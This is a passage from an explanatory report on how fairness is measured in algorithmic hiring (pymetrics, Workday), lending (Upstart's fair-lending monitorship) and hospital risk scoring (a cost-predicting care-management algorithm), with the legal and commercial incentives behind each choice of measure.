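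The researchers therefore tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which left 772 positions for the comparison involving Black applicants.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
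|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The 10.6 per cent is the more cautious of two figures. Running hundreds of significance tests will produce some false alarms, so the researchers applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5 per cent, or about four of the 82. Without the correction, they would have flagged 136 positions, or 17.6 per cent. They note that the uncorrected figure may matter just as much for enforcement, because a regulator can choose which employers to investigate.

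Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, describes the 26 per cent as a share of Black applicants, but it is a share of their applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one of the 82 positions is 30.7 per cent.

If these 82 positions had recommended Black applicants at the rate of the most recommended group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have succeeded, which implies an average gap of 29 percentage points. That would have raised the pooled rate for Black applicants to about 60 per cent, slightly above the rate for white applicants. So in the other positions, Black applicants must either have done comparatively well or have applied more often to jobs that recommended most people. Either would explain why the problem did not show in the pooled figures. In *Q&A*, an interview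 for Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, Bana told Smith (2026) that they had found roughly the first pattern.

The study's main weakness is that about 60 per cent of applicants gave no race, partly because employers can decide whether pymetrics may ask. The researchers expect that they undercounted the total harm, since they could not test positions with too few answers or count affected applicants who didn't answer. They are probably right about the number of people, but the rates are less certain because people who report their race may play the test's games differently from those who don't. The company had compared its records with those of four clients and found similar disclosure rates across groups, which is mildly reassuring.

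Some of the positions may also fall outside American law. A quarter of the employers were in Europe, the Middle East or Africa, and London was the most common city among applicants.

### People rejected everywhere

The same people also kept being rejected, a problem that neither way of calculating the impact ratio would detect. An applicant can take the pymetrics tests only once every 330 days, so her results are reused if she applies for other positions in that time. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent were rejected for all of them. If four models each rejected applicants independently at the average rate of 41.8 per cent, only about 3 per cent would be rejected by all four (0.418⁴).

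Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to employers' reliance on a single vendor. For comparison, they used an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, and rejections looked independent. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because the researchers designed the applications to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer used a different test.

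### The legal case for testing each job

The researchers call the pooled analysis an improper, or at least incomplete, reading of the federal guidelines. The guidelines assess adverse impact job by job because they are meant to identify discrimination by a particular employer. The 156 employers in the pymetrics data never made a joint hiring decision, so the pooled ratio describes a process that no applicant went through. This reasoning holds even though a 2025 executive order has put disparate-impact liability in doubt.

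Some pooling is statistically defensible, because more than half of the 1,746 positions had too little data to test individually for adverse impact on Black applicants. Grouping similar jobs would give larger samples but hide much of what the researchers found. When they combined positions by broad occupation, only architecture and engineering fell below 0.8, with ratios of 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Computing and mathematical jobs passed with a ratio of 0.81 for Black applicants, although 17 per cent of the 48 positions tested had adverse impact on that group. An auditor would do better to report every position that has enough data and pool only the rest.

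### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to apply in July 2023, requires employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* explains that the audit must include impact ratios and that the employer must tell applicants about the tool and what it evaluates.

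The law does not make clear how to group the decisions. The city's guidance includes an example in which a vendor gives an auditor data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues say the sample calculation "appears" to merge all the data, without separating employers or positions. If they are right, a vendor with results like pymetrics's could publish a ratio of 0.90 and comply, despite 82 failing positions. But the city's rules cannot explain the company's earlier practice, because the study's data end before the law took effect.

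Few employers have published audits. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 reports, covering 116 audits, and about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had one. The rest may not have been breaking the law. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that the final version of the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and gives employers broad discretion to judge whether theirs qualify. Many also lack data on applicants' race and gender. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law or exempt from it, and Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) named their study of the law *Null Compliance* after this problem. An employer that expects a bad ratio has a reason to decide that it is exempt.

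The city has done little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the responsible city agency's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. A lawsuit can still cost a company more than the city's civil penalties, which are up to $1,500 per violation according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

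### *Mobley v. Workday*

The largest such lawsuit is against a different vendor, Workday, and tests whether the maker of hiring software can itself be liable for discrimination. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), Derek Mobley, who is Black, disabled and over 40, sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him on all three grounds. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective action over age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that a judge has also let claims under California law proceed.

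The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to deny the request and break up the age collective. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the company's two filings. Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that each customer chose whether to switch on the disputed features. It says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000 people. It also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages. The court has not ruled on these arguments, and a hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

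Workday also says that a court would have to decide separately for each job whether it had acted as an employer's agent. This argument concerns who made the decisions, not how to calculate an impact ratio. Testing each job separately exposed the problem at pymetrics, but Workday's argument shows that a vendor can gain from separating jobs as well as from pooling them. If the plaintiffs had to proceed one job at a time, many would have claims too small to be worth a lawyer's time, and many jobs would have too few applicants to reveal a disparity.

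### How far interest explains the pooled result

Federal agencies set the four-fifths rule in 1978, but pymetrics itself chose to publish a pooled result, so its interests had the most room to influence that decision. The choice clearly made a difference, since analyzing each position separately would have shown 82 failures for Black applicants alone.

Testing combinations of race and sex would have produced even worse results. About 44 per cent of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Part of the increase is an artefact, because each group's recommendation rate is compared with the highest rate among a larger number of groups. The researchers had no data on job performance, so the models' error rates and predictive parity are unknown.

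If pymetrics was right that removing features reduces accuracy only slightly, it could have corrected the 82 positions by retraining the models without making them much less useful to employers. Bommasani and colleagues could not check whether less discriminatory models were available. White applicants would have faced more competition for interviews, but would not necessarily have lost recommendations, because the system uses a threshold rather than a quota. The commercial risk was probably a bigger problem than the technical drawbacks, because a report listing the failing positions would have given rejected applicants evidence against the company's clients.

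There is little sign that pymetrics changed its preferred measure of fairness as its incentives changed. The company relied on the same rule throughout, and the data stop four months after its sale in August 2022, long before federal policy changed. The best evidence that incentives mattered is the company's caution about combinations of race and sex, where legal risk discouraged it from doing more.

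New York City, which doesn't sell hiring software, seems to accept pooling too. Convenience alone may explain this, because a vendor's data arrive in one large file and jobs with few applicants give unreliable ratios. But the psychologists' rejection of equal outcomes suggests that the ratio is popular because of the law, not because experts agree about fairness.

Several facts suggest that pymetrics did not set out to hide discrimination. It tried to remove disparities from every model before release. It gave Bommasani and colleagues its data voluntarily, and its staff helped them understand it. The agreement let the company review the paper for 30 days and remove confidential information, but not block or change the findings. Bana had expected the company's algorithms to be an example of best practice. Opening its records would have been a strange risk if pymetrics had known about the 82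 positions, but not if it trusted its own pooled results and expected to pass again.

It is still unclear why pymetrics's checks missed so much. The bias group may have differed too much from real applicants. Pymetrics may also have pooled results in its later tests, since the 1,746 positions used only 555 models. If it re-tested each model on all of that model's applicants, each test would have combined about three positions on average. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

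Most likely, pymetrics did what the law and its customers seemed to require, and nobody involved had a reason to look further. The company wanted to sell a test that passed, and employers wanted to buy one. Pymetrics's openness then brought it bad publicity that more secretive competitors have avoided. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their study will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

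Even a perfect ratio in every position would not show that the games identify good employees. Wilson and colleagues did not examine whether they do, but urged pymetrics to publish validation results that it had shown them in confidence. Validation also matters legally, because a vendor that reports only a pooled pass can make it seem unnecessary to prove the test is job-related for the very jobs where a court might demand that proof.

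## Upstart: how much accuracy a lender must give up

Upstart is an American company whose software approves and prices consumer loans. From 2020 to 2024 it let an outside law firm test its models for discrimination. Upstart and the law firm both used the impact ratio, which was low for Black applicants, but they disagreed about how much predictive accuracy Upstart should give up to raise it.

### The model and its monitor

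Banks and investors fund Upstart's loans and pay Upstart a fee for each loan that an applicant accepts. Upstart's model predicts how likely an applicant is to default and how likely she is to repay early, which costs the investor interest. Upstart combines the two predictions into a forecast of the loan's cash flow, which it uses to set the price and decide whether to approve her. The model's data include the applicant's education, and Upstart said that using it would help people with short credit histories.

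In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that this kind of lending charged people who had attended minority-serving colleges more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed the finding. In December the group, Upstart and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Upstart paid for the work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*

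Before the tests began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their entrants' average SAT and ACT scores. *Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) reports that only 4 per cent of historically Black colleges had an average SAT score in the top half of these groupings. Upstart switched to graduates' average income, which it adjusts for minority-serving colleges. If graduates of such a college earn 10 per cent more than the average for minority-serving colleges, Upstart treats the college as 10 per cent above the average for all colleges, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of the monitor's four reports. So the company was, in at least one place, willing to override raw data for the sake of fairness.

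### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

American law distinguished two kinds of discrimination in lending. Disparate treatment means basing decisions on race or another protected characteristic, or on a close proxy for it. A close proxy is a variable that predicts repayment solely or largely because it correlates with the characteristic. The monitor found no single variable that was likely to be a close proxy for race, national origin or sex. Some variables could predict whether an applicant was 62 or older, but their value to the model did not come mainly from age. The monitor could not test the combinations of variables that a machine-learning model creates internally.

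Disparate impact requires no intent to discriminate. The analysis follows the same three steps as in employment cases. The first is to determine whether the model disproportionately harms a protected group, the second whether it serves a legitimate business need, and the third whether a less discriminatory alternative would still serve that need.

The monitor first compared approval rates without adjusting for creditworthiness. It reasoned that even legitimate criteria may have less discriminatory substitutes, and that adjusting would hide disparities those substitutes could reduce. The impact ratio for Black applicants, compared with white applicants, was below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for a disparity large enough to matter. The public reports do not give the exact figure. The monitor also found some gaps in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but all were below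 its threshold for prices.

The monitor had found small pricing disparities and warned that its method could not rule out proxies. But in a joint press release with the two advocacy organisations, Upstart (2024) said the monitor had confirmed that the company's model caused no disparities in price and used no variables that pointed to an applicant's race, sex, age or national origin.

The monitor assumed that Upstart could pass the second step, since predicting cash flow accurately is probably a legitimate need. For the third step, it retrained the model many times with different combinations of variables and settings. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the third report, concentrates on two of these models and measures accuracy in points on Upstart's own error scale, where a lower score means a more accurate model.

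| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Their annual rate of return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

Both models would have raised the impact ratio for Black applicants. Model 4 would have brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90, but the monitor considered its loss of accuracy too large. The monitor thought Model 2 was probably a viable alternative. To protect commercially sensitive information, the monitor left the existing model's total error out of the public report, so outsiders can't tell what percentage of that error 4.8 points represents.

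Two further tests made Model 2's loss of accuracy look less serious. When the monitor looked only at default, Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the existing model did. This suggests its extra error came mostly from predicting early repayment, which costs investors money but doesn't hurt borrowers. The test is fairly coarse, however, because it checks whether a model sorts borrowers correctly, not whether it gets the exact probabilities Upstart needs for pricing right.

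The monitor also trained a pair of simplified models on loans from before December 2018. The less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse than the other on held-out loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The monitor divided the early 2019 loans into five parts, and the less discriminatory model did better on two of them. However, the monitor had used data up to 2021 to decide which variables to remove, so the test was not a true forecast.

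Upstart replaced its model before the monitor finished this work, so the monitor could not recommend Model 2 and instead asked Upstart to use the same method on future models.

### Two ways to measure a loss

Upstart adopted nearly all of the method but rejected the rule for deciding when an alternative is accurate enough. To estimate a model's error, Upstart divides its loan data into parts, trains the model on all but one part, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until it has tested the model on every part. The error varies from part to part because some happen to contain borrowers who are harder to predict.

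Invented figures show how the two sides could look at the same results and disagree.

| Part of the data | Existing model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 975 | 5 |
| 2 | 985 | 989 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
| 4 | 1,015 | 1,021 | 6 |
| 5 | 1,030 | 1,035 | 5 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
| Standard error of the average | 10.6 | 10.8 | 0.3 |

The monitor began with the uncertainty in the existing model. A standard error of 10.6 means that the average would have about a 68 per cent chance of falling within 10.6 points of 1,000 on another set of similar data. The alternative's average of 1,005 is inside that range, so the monitor would accept it. For Upstart's real model the standard error was 10 points, which is why Model 2 passed and Model 4 failed. Model 4 would have passed under the wider 95 per cent range of 20 points, but the monitor thought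 the narrower range would be easier to defend in court.

Upstart compared the two models on each part, making at least 15 comparisons. In the invented example, the alternative is worse every time, by about 5 points. The uncertainty in that difference is only 0.3 points, because a part that is hard for one model is also hard for the other. Upstart would conclude that the alternative is measurably worse and reject it.

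Upstart's comparison is the statistically better way to find out whether the alternative model is less accurate. The monitor answered that a real difference can still be too small to matter. Upstart releases its model knowing that the error might be 10 points higher than average, and evidently considers that good enough for its business. It would be hard to argue that a model expected to be 4.8 points worse could not serve the same business.

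That argument has a gap, because tolerating unavoidable variation is different from accepting an avoidable loss. A shopkeeper whose weekly takings vary by $1,000 would still notice a permanent fall of $500. The monitor's range also depends on how many comparisons Upstart runs. With 15 instead of 5, the range shrinks to about 5 points, although the commercial cost of a given loss stays the same. Model 2 would still have passed narrowly with 15 comparisons.

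The monitor had a stronger argument when it compared Upstart with other lenders. Some lenders keep using a model until its performance falls by more than, say, 5 per cent, so they can hardly reject a fairer model over a smaller loss. Upstart, however, typically replaces its model for an average gain of as little as one point, so 4.8 points is a lot by its own standards.

Upstart's standard would rule out an alternative model for any measurable loss of accuracy. A developer builds the existing model to score as well as possible on its chosen measure of accuracy, so an alternative built partly for another purpose will usually score a little worse. The monitor warned that under such a standard lenders may "rarely if ever" adopt fairer models, and an elaborate testing programme could become window-dressing. Upstart replied that its own approach could reduce disparities substantially, but the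 monitor did not verify this claim.

The law did not settle the argument. At the time, the test in the official commentary on the credit discrimination rules was whether a lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with a less disparate impact. Some courts require an alternative to be "equally effective", and some of those have said that this need not mean identically effective. The monitor thought a court would probably accept a model like Model 2 but conceded that the court might side with Upstart. A limit on losses agreed in advance, which some lenders already use, would have avoided the statistical dispute. The parties tried to find another standard but could not.

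### Whose money was at stake

Model 2 would have increased Upstart's direct revenue, because the company earns a fee on every loan an applicant accepts. The banks and investors would have borne the expected loss, funding 3.7 per cent more loans for 3.6 per cent less profit, or about 7 per cent less profit per loan. Upstart told the monitor that it depends on these funders' capital and that they are highly sensitive to accuracy. If its loans kept underperforming, they could invest elsewhere.

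Upstart's objection fits the interest argument well, particularly the part about the parties a developer answers to. Upstart objected to a model that would have brought it more fees, and it gave its partners' reaction as the reason. This does not show that the objection was insincere or mistaken. Kareem Saleh, whose company FairPlay AI sells fairness tests, told American Banker that "reasonable people could disagree" on the question.

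The estimate of the loss is also uncertain. It assumes that the existing model predicts every loan correctly, which the monitor knew to be false. On loans from 2017 and early 2018, the existing model and both alternatives predicted more defaults than occurred. If some of the people Upstart refuses would have repaid, lending to them could offset part of the loss. Stephen Hayes, who led the monitor's legal team, said that lenders are "probably kidding" themselves if they treat half a percentage point on a performance measure as the line between profit and loss.

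Another reason, according to Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of public policy, was that banking regulators had shown no sign of accepting worse predictions of default. He recalled lenders before the subprime mortgage crisis who didn't care whether borrowers could repay. His point is a good reason to be wary of Model 4, which would have labelled slightly more eventual defaulters as safe. It is a weaker objection to Model 2, which predicted default about as well as the existing model.

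Upstart instead proposed a *special purpose credit program*, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows lenders to set up for disadvantaged groups. The program would have used applicants' census tracts to target certain groups for lower interest rates. Only partner banks that chose to take part would have borne the cost, and the main model would have stayed as accurate as before. The monitor and the two advocacy organisations declined to endorse the plan but expressed no view on its merits.

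### When a disparity triggers a search

Upstart adopted the monitor's threshold of 0.90 for starting a search for alternatives, which is stricter than the four-fifths rule that pymetrics used in hiring. But it planned to use its newest search technique, *adversarial debiasing*, only when the ratio was below 0.80, citing operating costs. In this technique, a second model detects disparities in the first, and the first is trained to reduce them while staying accurate. The monitor recommended using the technique, if it worked, whenever the ratio was below 0.90.

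If Upstart approved 56 per cent of white applicants, as the example lender does in group A, a Black approval rate below about 50 per cent would trigger a search for alternatives, but only a rate below about 45 per cent would trigger a search with the new technique. At 47 per cent, Upstart would normally use a more traditional method. With either method, it could still reject any alternative that was measurably less accurate.

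The exception involves Upstart's separate test of whether the model over-predicts default for a protected group relative to its comparison group. Suppose the model predicts that 12 per cent of Black borrowers and 10 per cent of white borrowers will default, but 10 per cent of each group actually default. The model has overstated the risk of Black borrowers. If the impact ratio is also below 0.90, Upstart uses the new technique to correct the error.

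This is a limited test of calibration. It compares average predictions with average outcomes, whereas full calibration requires them to match at every score. It also leaves out refused applicants, whose repayment Upstart never observes. A model can pass this test with a very low impact ratio if the group it approves less often does default more.

Correcting over-prediction should also be profitable, because the people it affects are less likely to default than the model predicts, and the lender can lend to more of them or attract them with lower rates. Reducing a disparity that remains in a well-calibrated model is more likely to cost investors money. Upstart's plan therefore used its best tool, at a higher threshold, for the kind of fairness that costs investors less. The monitor agreed that over-prediction for a protected group would be a serious problem but insisted that it was a separate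 one.

### Whether equal approval is the right target

Hoopes also objected that the impact ratio depends on who applies. Suppose one lender advertises widely, attracts 1,000 Black applicants and approves 300. Another sends offers only to people with good credit, attracts 100 Black applicants and approves 45. If both approve half their white applicants, the first has a ratio of 0.6 and the second 0.9, although the first lends to more than six times as many Black borrowers. The monitor acknowledged the problem, and in its final report warned lenders not to be reassured by a passing test result if their marketing has already screened out disadvantaged applicants.

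A more basic objection, which Hardt and colleagues also raised, is that a lender can equalize approval rates while choosing borrowers carefully in only one group. Caro, Gillis and Nelson imagine a lender that approves half of each group, using accurate scores for one and coin flips for the other. The approval rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1, but the lender rejects half of the applicants in the second group who would have repaid.

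They argue that something like this happens in practice, because minority borrowers tend to have shorter or thinner credit histories, which makes their scores less reliable. They therefore want regulators to also consider validity, or how closely a lender's decisions follow repayment. They mainly measure it by the share of eventual repayers whom the lender approves, so equal validity in this sense is the same as equal opportunity. They point out that Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to make credit "equally available to all credit-worthy customers", which is closer to this measure than to equal approval rates.

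The two aims can conflict. In one of the paper's diagrams, a new source of data leads a lender to refuse three people it used to approve and approve two it used to refuse. The group's approval rate falls, but more of its members who would repay get loans. Caro and colleagues also simulated 81 new variables that a lender might add to its model. Many widened the gap in approval rates while narrowing the gap in validity. A lender judged only on approval rates would hesitate to use any of these.

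They propose that a regulator decide how much each gap counts. Suppose a variable widens the approval gap by 0.5 percentage points and narrows the validity gap by 1.2. A regulator that weighted the gaps equally would allow the variable, but one that gave the approval gap more than 2.4 times the weight of the validity gap would not.

In the monitor's defense, it used the impact ratio to decide when to look for a better model and never required equal approval rates. Its conditions also ruled out any alternative that predicted meaningfully less accurately for some groups, which would have excluded the coin-flipping lender's solution. But the monitor never ran that check on Model 2 because Upstart had already moved on, so nobody knows whether Model 2 would have passed.

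Validity is also much harder to measure than approval rates, since it depends on how refused applicants would have behaved. Caro and colleagues suggest estimating this from people's other loans, loans that competitors gave them, or tests on standard sets of applicants. Their most reliable method is to lend to a small random sample of refused applicants. A lender that disliked the result of one method could argue for another.

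The paper also doesn't support Upstart's refusal to accept any measurable loss of accuracy. Caro and colleagues find it troubling that even a slight gain in accuracy can justify any disparity, and suggest weighing the size of the gain against the harm. Upstart's over-prediction test doesn't measure validity. A model could predict Black borrowers' average default rate perfectly but give most of them the same middling score, which could lead the lender to reject many who would have repaid.

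Education data might improve validity for people with little credit history, as Upstart claims. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, was able to check this. In 2017 it gave Upstart a no-action letter, a temporary promise not to bring a case against the company under the credit discrimination law. A second letter, in 2020, required Upstart to report adverse impact and accuracy by group. Those results are not public, and the arrangement ended in 2022 at Upstart's request.

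### The incentive weakens in 2026

Legal pressure on lenders was increasing when the monitorship ended in 2024. According to Caro and colleagues, the CFPB had begun to require lenders to look for less discriminatory models themselves, which had been the plaintiff's job in a lawsuit.

The bureau reversed its position in April 2026, when it published a final rule changing Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The new text, in force since 21 July, rejects disparate-impact liability under the Act, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. A neutral criterion is still unlawful if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic. But this regulation no longer requires Upstart to give up any accuracy to reduce an unintended disparity.

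The rule might discourage lenders from looking for alternatives. Caro and colleagues noted in 2024 that some compliance experts already thought it risky to choose a model because of its effects on racial groups, since this could count as disparate treatment. The rule gives lenders less reason to worry about a disparity and more reason to worry that removing a variable to approve more Black applicants will bring that charge.

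The Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases on 7 August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The commission argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively force companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

Upstart's proposed remedy has also lost regulatory support. Under the new Regulation B, a for-profit lender can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special purpose credit program. On 25 August, seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged these programs, according to Volkova's *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (2026).

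Cooley warns that lenders may still be liable for disparate impact under state laws and the Fair Housing Act. The Act covers only housing-related credit, so state laws matter more for ordinary consumer loans. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reported in September that California's legislature had passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement.

The federal rule may not survive either. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued in federal court to challenge it (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Legal Defense Fund, which helped set up the Upstart monitorship, is one of the organisations representing them.

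Place (2026) reported in *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* that banks had begun to close special purpose credit programs before the August announcement. This suggests that regulators' attitudes had helped to keep the programs going, although a bank might also close one it believed in if it expected a ban.

Outsiders would find it harder to notice a change in a lender's fairness tests than the closure of a lending programme. A lender could lower its threshold from 0.90 to 0.80, or stop searching for alternatives, without telling its applicants. If self-interest drives the choice of measure, lenders are likely to keep testing for over-predicted default longer than they keep searching for alternatives when the impact ratio is low, because those tests help them find profitable borrowers whatever the law requires.

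## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Upstart and its monitor disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should give up, but both accepted that the model should predict a loan's cash flow. In a 2019 health care case, the prediction target itself was the problem. American hospitals used a risk score to find patients who needed extra care. Researchers tested the score for calibration and found that it treated Black and white patients alike when checked against their later medical costs, but not when checked against how ill they were.

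### What the score was for

Many hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals buy software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used products in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Their paper does not name it, but Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identifies it as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group sold through its Optum division. Health systems used it for 100 million people, according to KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019).

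The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software scored each patient using insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, prescriptions and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

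The score predicted the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Using it this way assumes that the most expensive patients have the greatest needs, and that patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from the programme.

### One measure, two verdicts

Calibration means that patients with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their race. Obermeyer and his co-authors chose this measure because it suited the way hospitals used the score. They later explained the choice in more detail in a guide for organisations, *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021). Places in a care programme are scarce, so giving one to a patient who doesn't need it deprives somebody who does. For emergency departments, where a quick first assessment takes few resources, they cared more about how often a triage rule missed a critical condition.

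They then tested calibration against two different outcomes.

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost that year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost that year, top 5 per cent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The costs matched to within about 4 per cent, but the Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic conditions. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers estimated that the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30 per cent difference in mortality.

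Both results are possible because hospitals and doctors spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Over the whole sample, Black patients had 58 per cent more active conditions than white patients but cost only 12 per cent more. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. A smaller share of the spending on Black patients went to specialists and inpatient surgery, and a larger share to emergency visits and dialysis. A more accurate cost model would have reproduced these spending differences more closely.

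The impact ratio, which pymetrics and Upstart used, would have been misleading here. Black patients made up 12 per cent of the sample and 17.7 per cent of those above the automatic threshold, so the software selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. An auditor looking only at selection rates would have concluded that the software disadvantaged white patients.

### Where the 46.5 per cent comes from

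The paper's best-known finding, which comes from a simulation, is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers compared a white patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it, and gave the Black patient the place if she had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the next two patients were equally ill. The swaps moved about 29 of every 100 places from white to Black patients.

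No hospital could do this in advance, because the simulation uses patients' actual health in the year the score is supposed to predict. It also swaps only white patients for Black ones, so a very sick white patient below the threshold never gets a place. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes 46.5 per cent as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the researchers who ran the simulation tested that change separately and found a smaller effect. They trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in what they predicted, one of them predicting "avoidable cost", which means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

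| Target | Black share of top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the algorithm's target from total cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, even though the input data and training method stayed the same.

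Doctors did little to correct the original score. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, close to the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

### Whether cost served anyone's interest

The software's customers had a financial reason to predict cost. The patients in the study were covered by contracts that pass some of the financial risk of their care to the hospital, and a hospital that loses money on expensive patients wants to know who they will be. In response to the study, UnitedHealth said its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", Government Technology reported. Obermeyer and his co-authors themselves call the choice of cost reasonable, since the programme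 exists partly to save money.

So far this fits the interest argument, but the results for the three targets complicate it. Care management programmes mostly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to save money should therefore look for avoidable costs. Total cost is the right target for forecasting a budget, but the model trained on it was not the best at finding avoidable costs. Its top group accounted for 18.7 per cent of them, compared with 21.5 per cent for the model trained on avoidable costs and 18.2 per cent for the model trained on illness. The hospital could have ranked patients by illness and lost almost none of the potential savings.

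Convenience explains more of the choice to predict cost. Costs are well measured and already in insurers' claims records, while illness has many dimensions and no single agreed measure. *Improving Risk Stratification Using AI and Social Determinants of Health* notes that other useful data, such as hospitals' admission and discharge feeds, are hard to build into a model, so health plans and state Medicaid agencies (which insure people on low incomes) have relied mainly on claims.

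Insurance claims contain diagnoses as well as costs, and the software already used those diagnoses as inputs. When its maker later checked the researchers' findings, it counted chronic conditions for 3.7 million patients. The maker could have trained the software on a measure of illness much earlier, so a lack of data is a poor excuse for predicting cost.

Habit probably explains the choice to predict cost better than the vendor's profit motive does, since nearly everyone in the field made the same choice. The Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used tools, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar models, although they had no software to sell. Some of these organisations pay medical bills, so they have a financial interest too.

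### Changing the target with the maker

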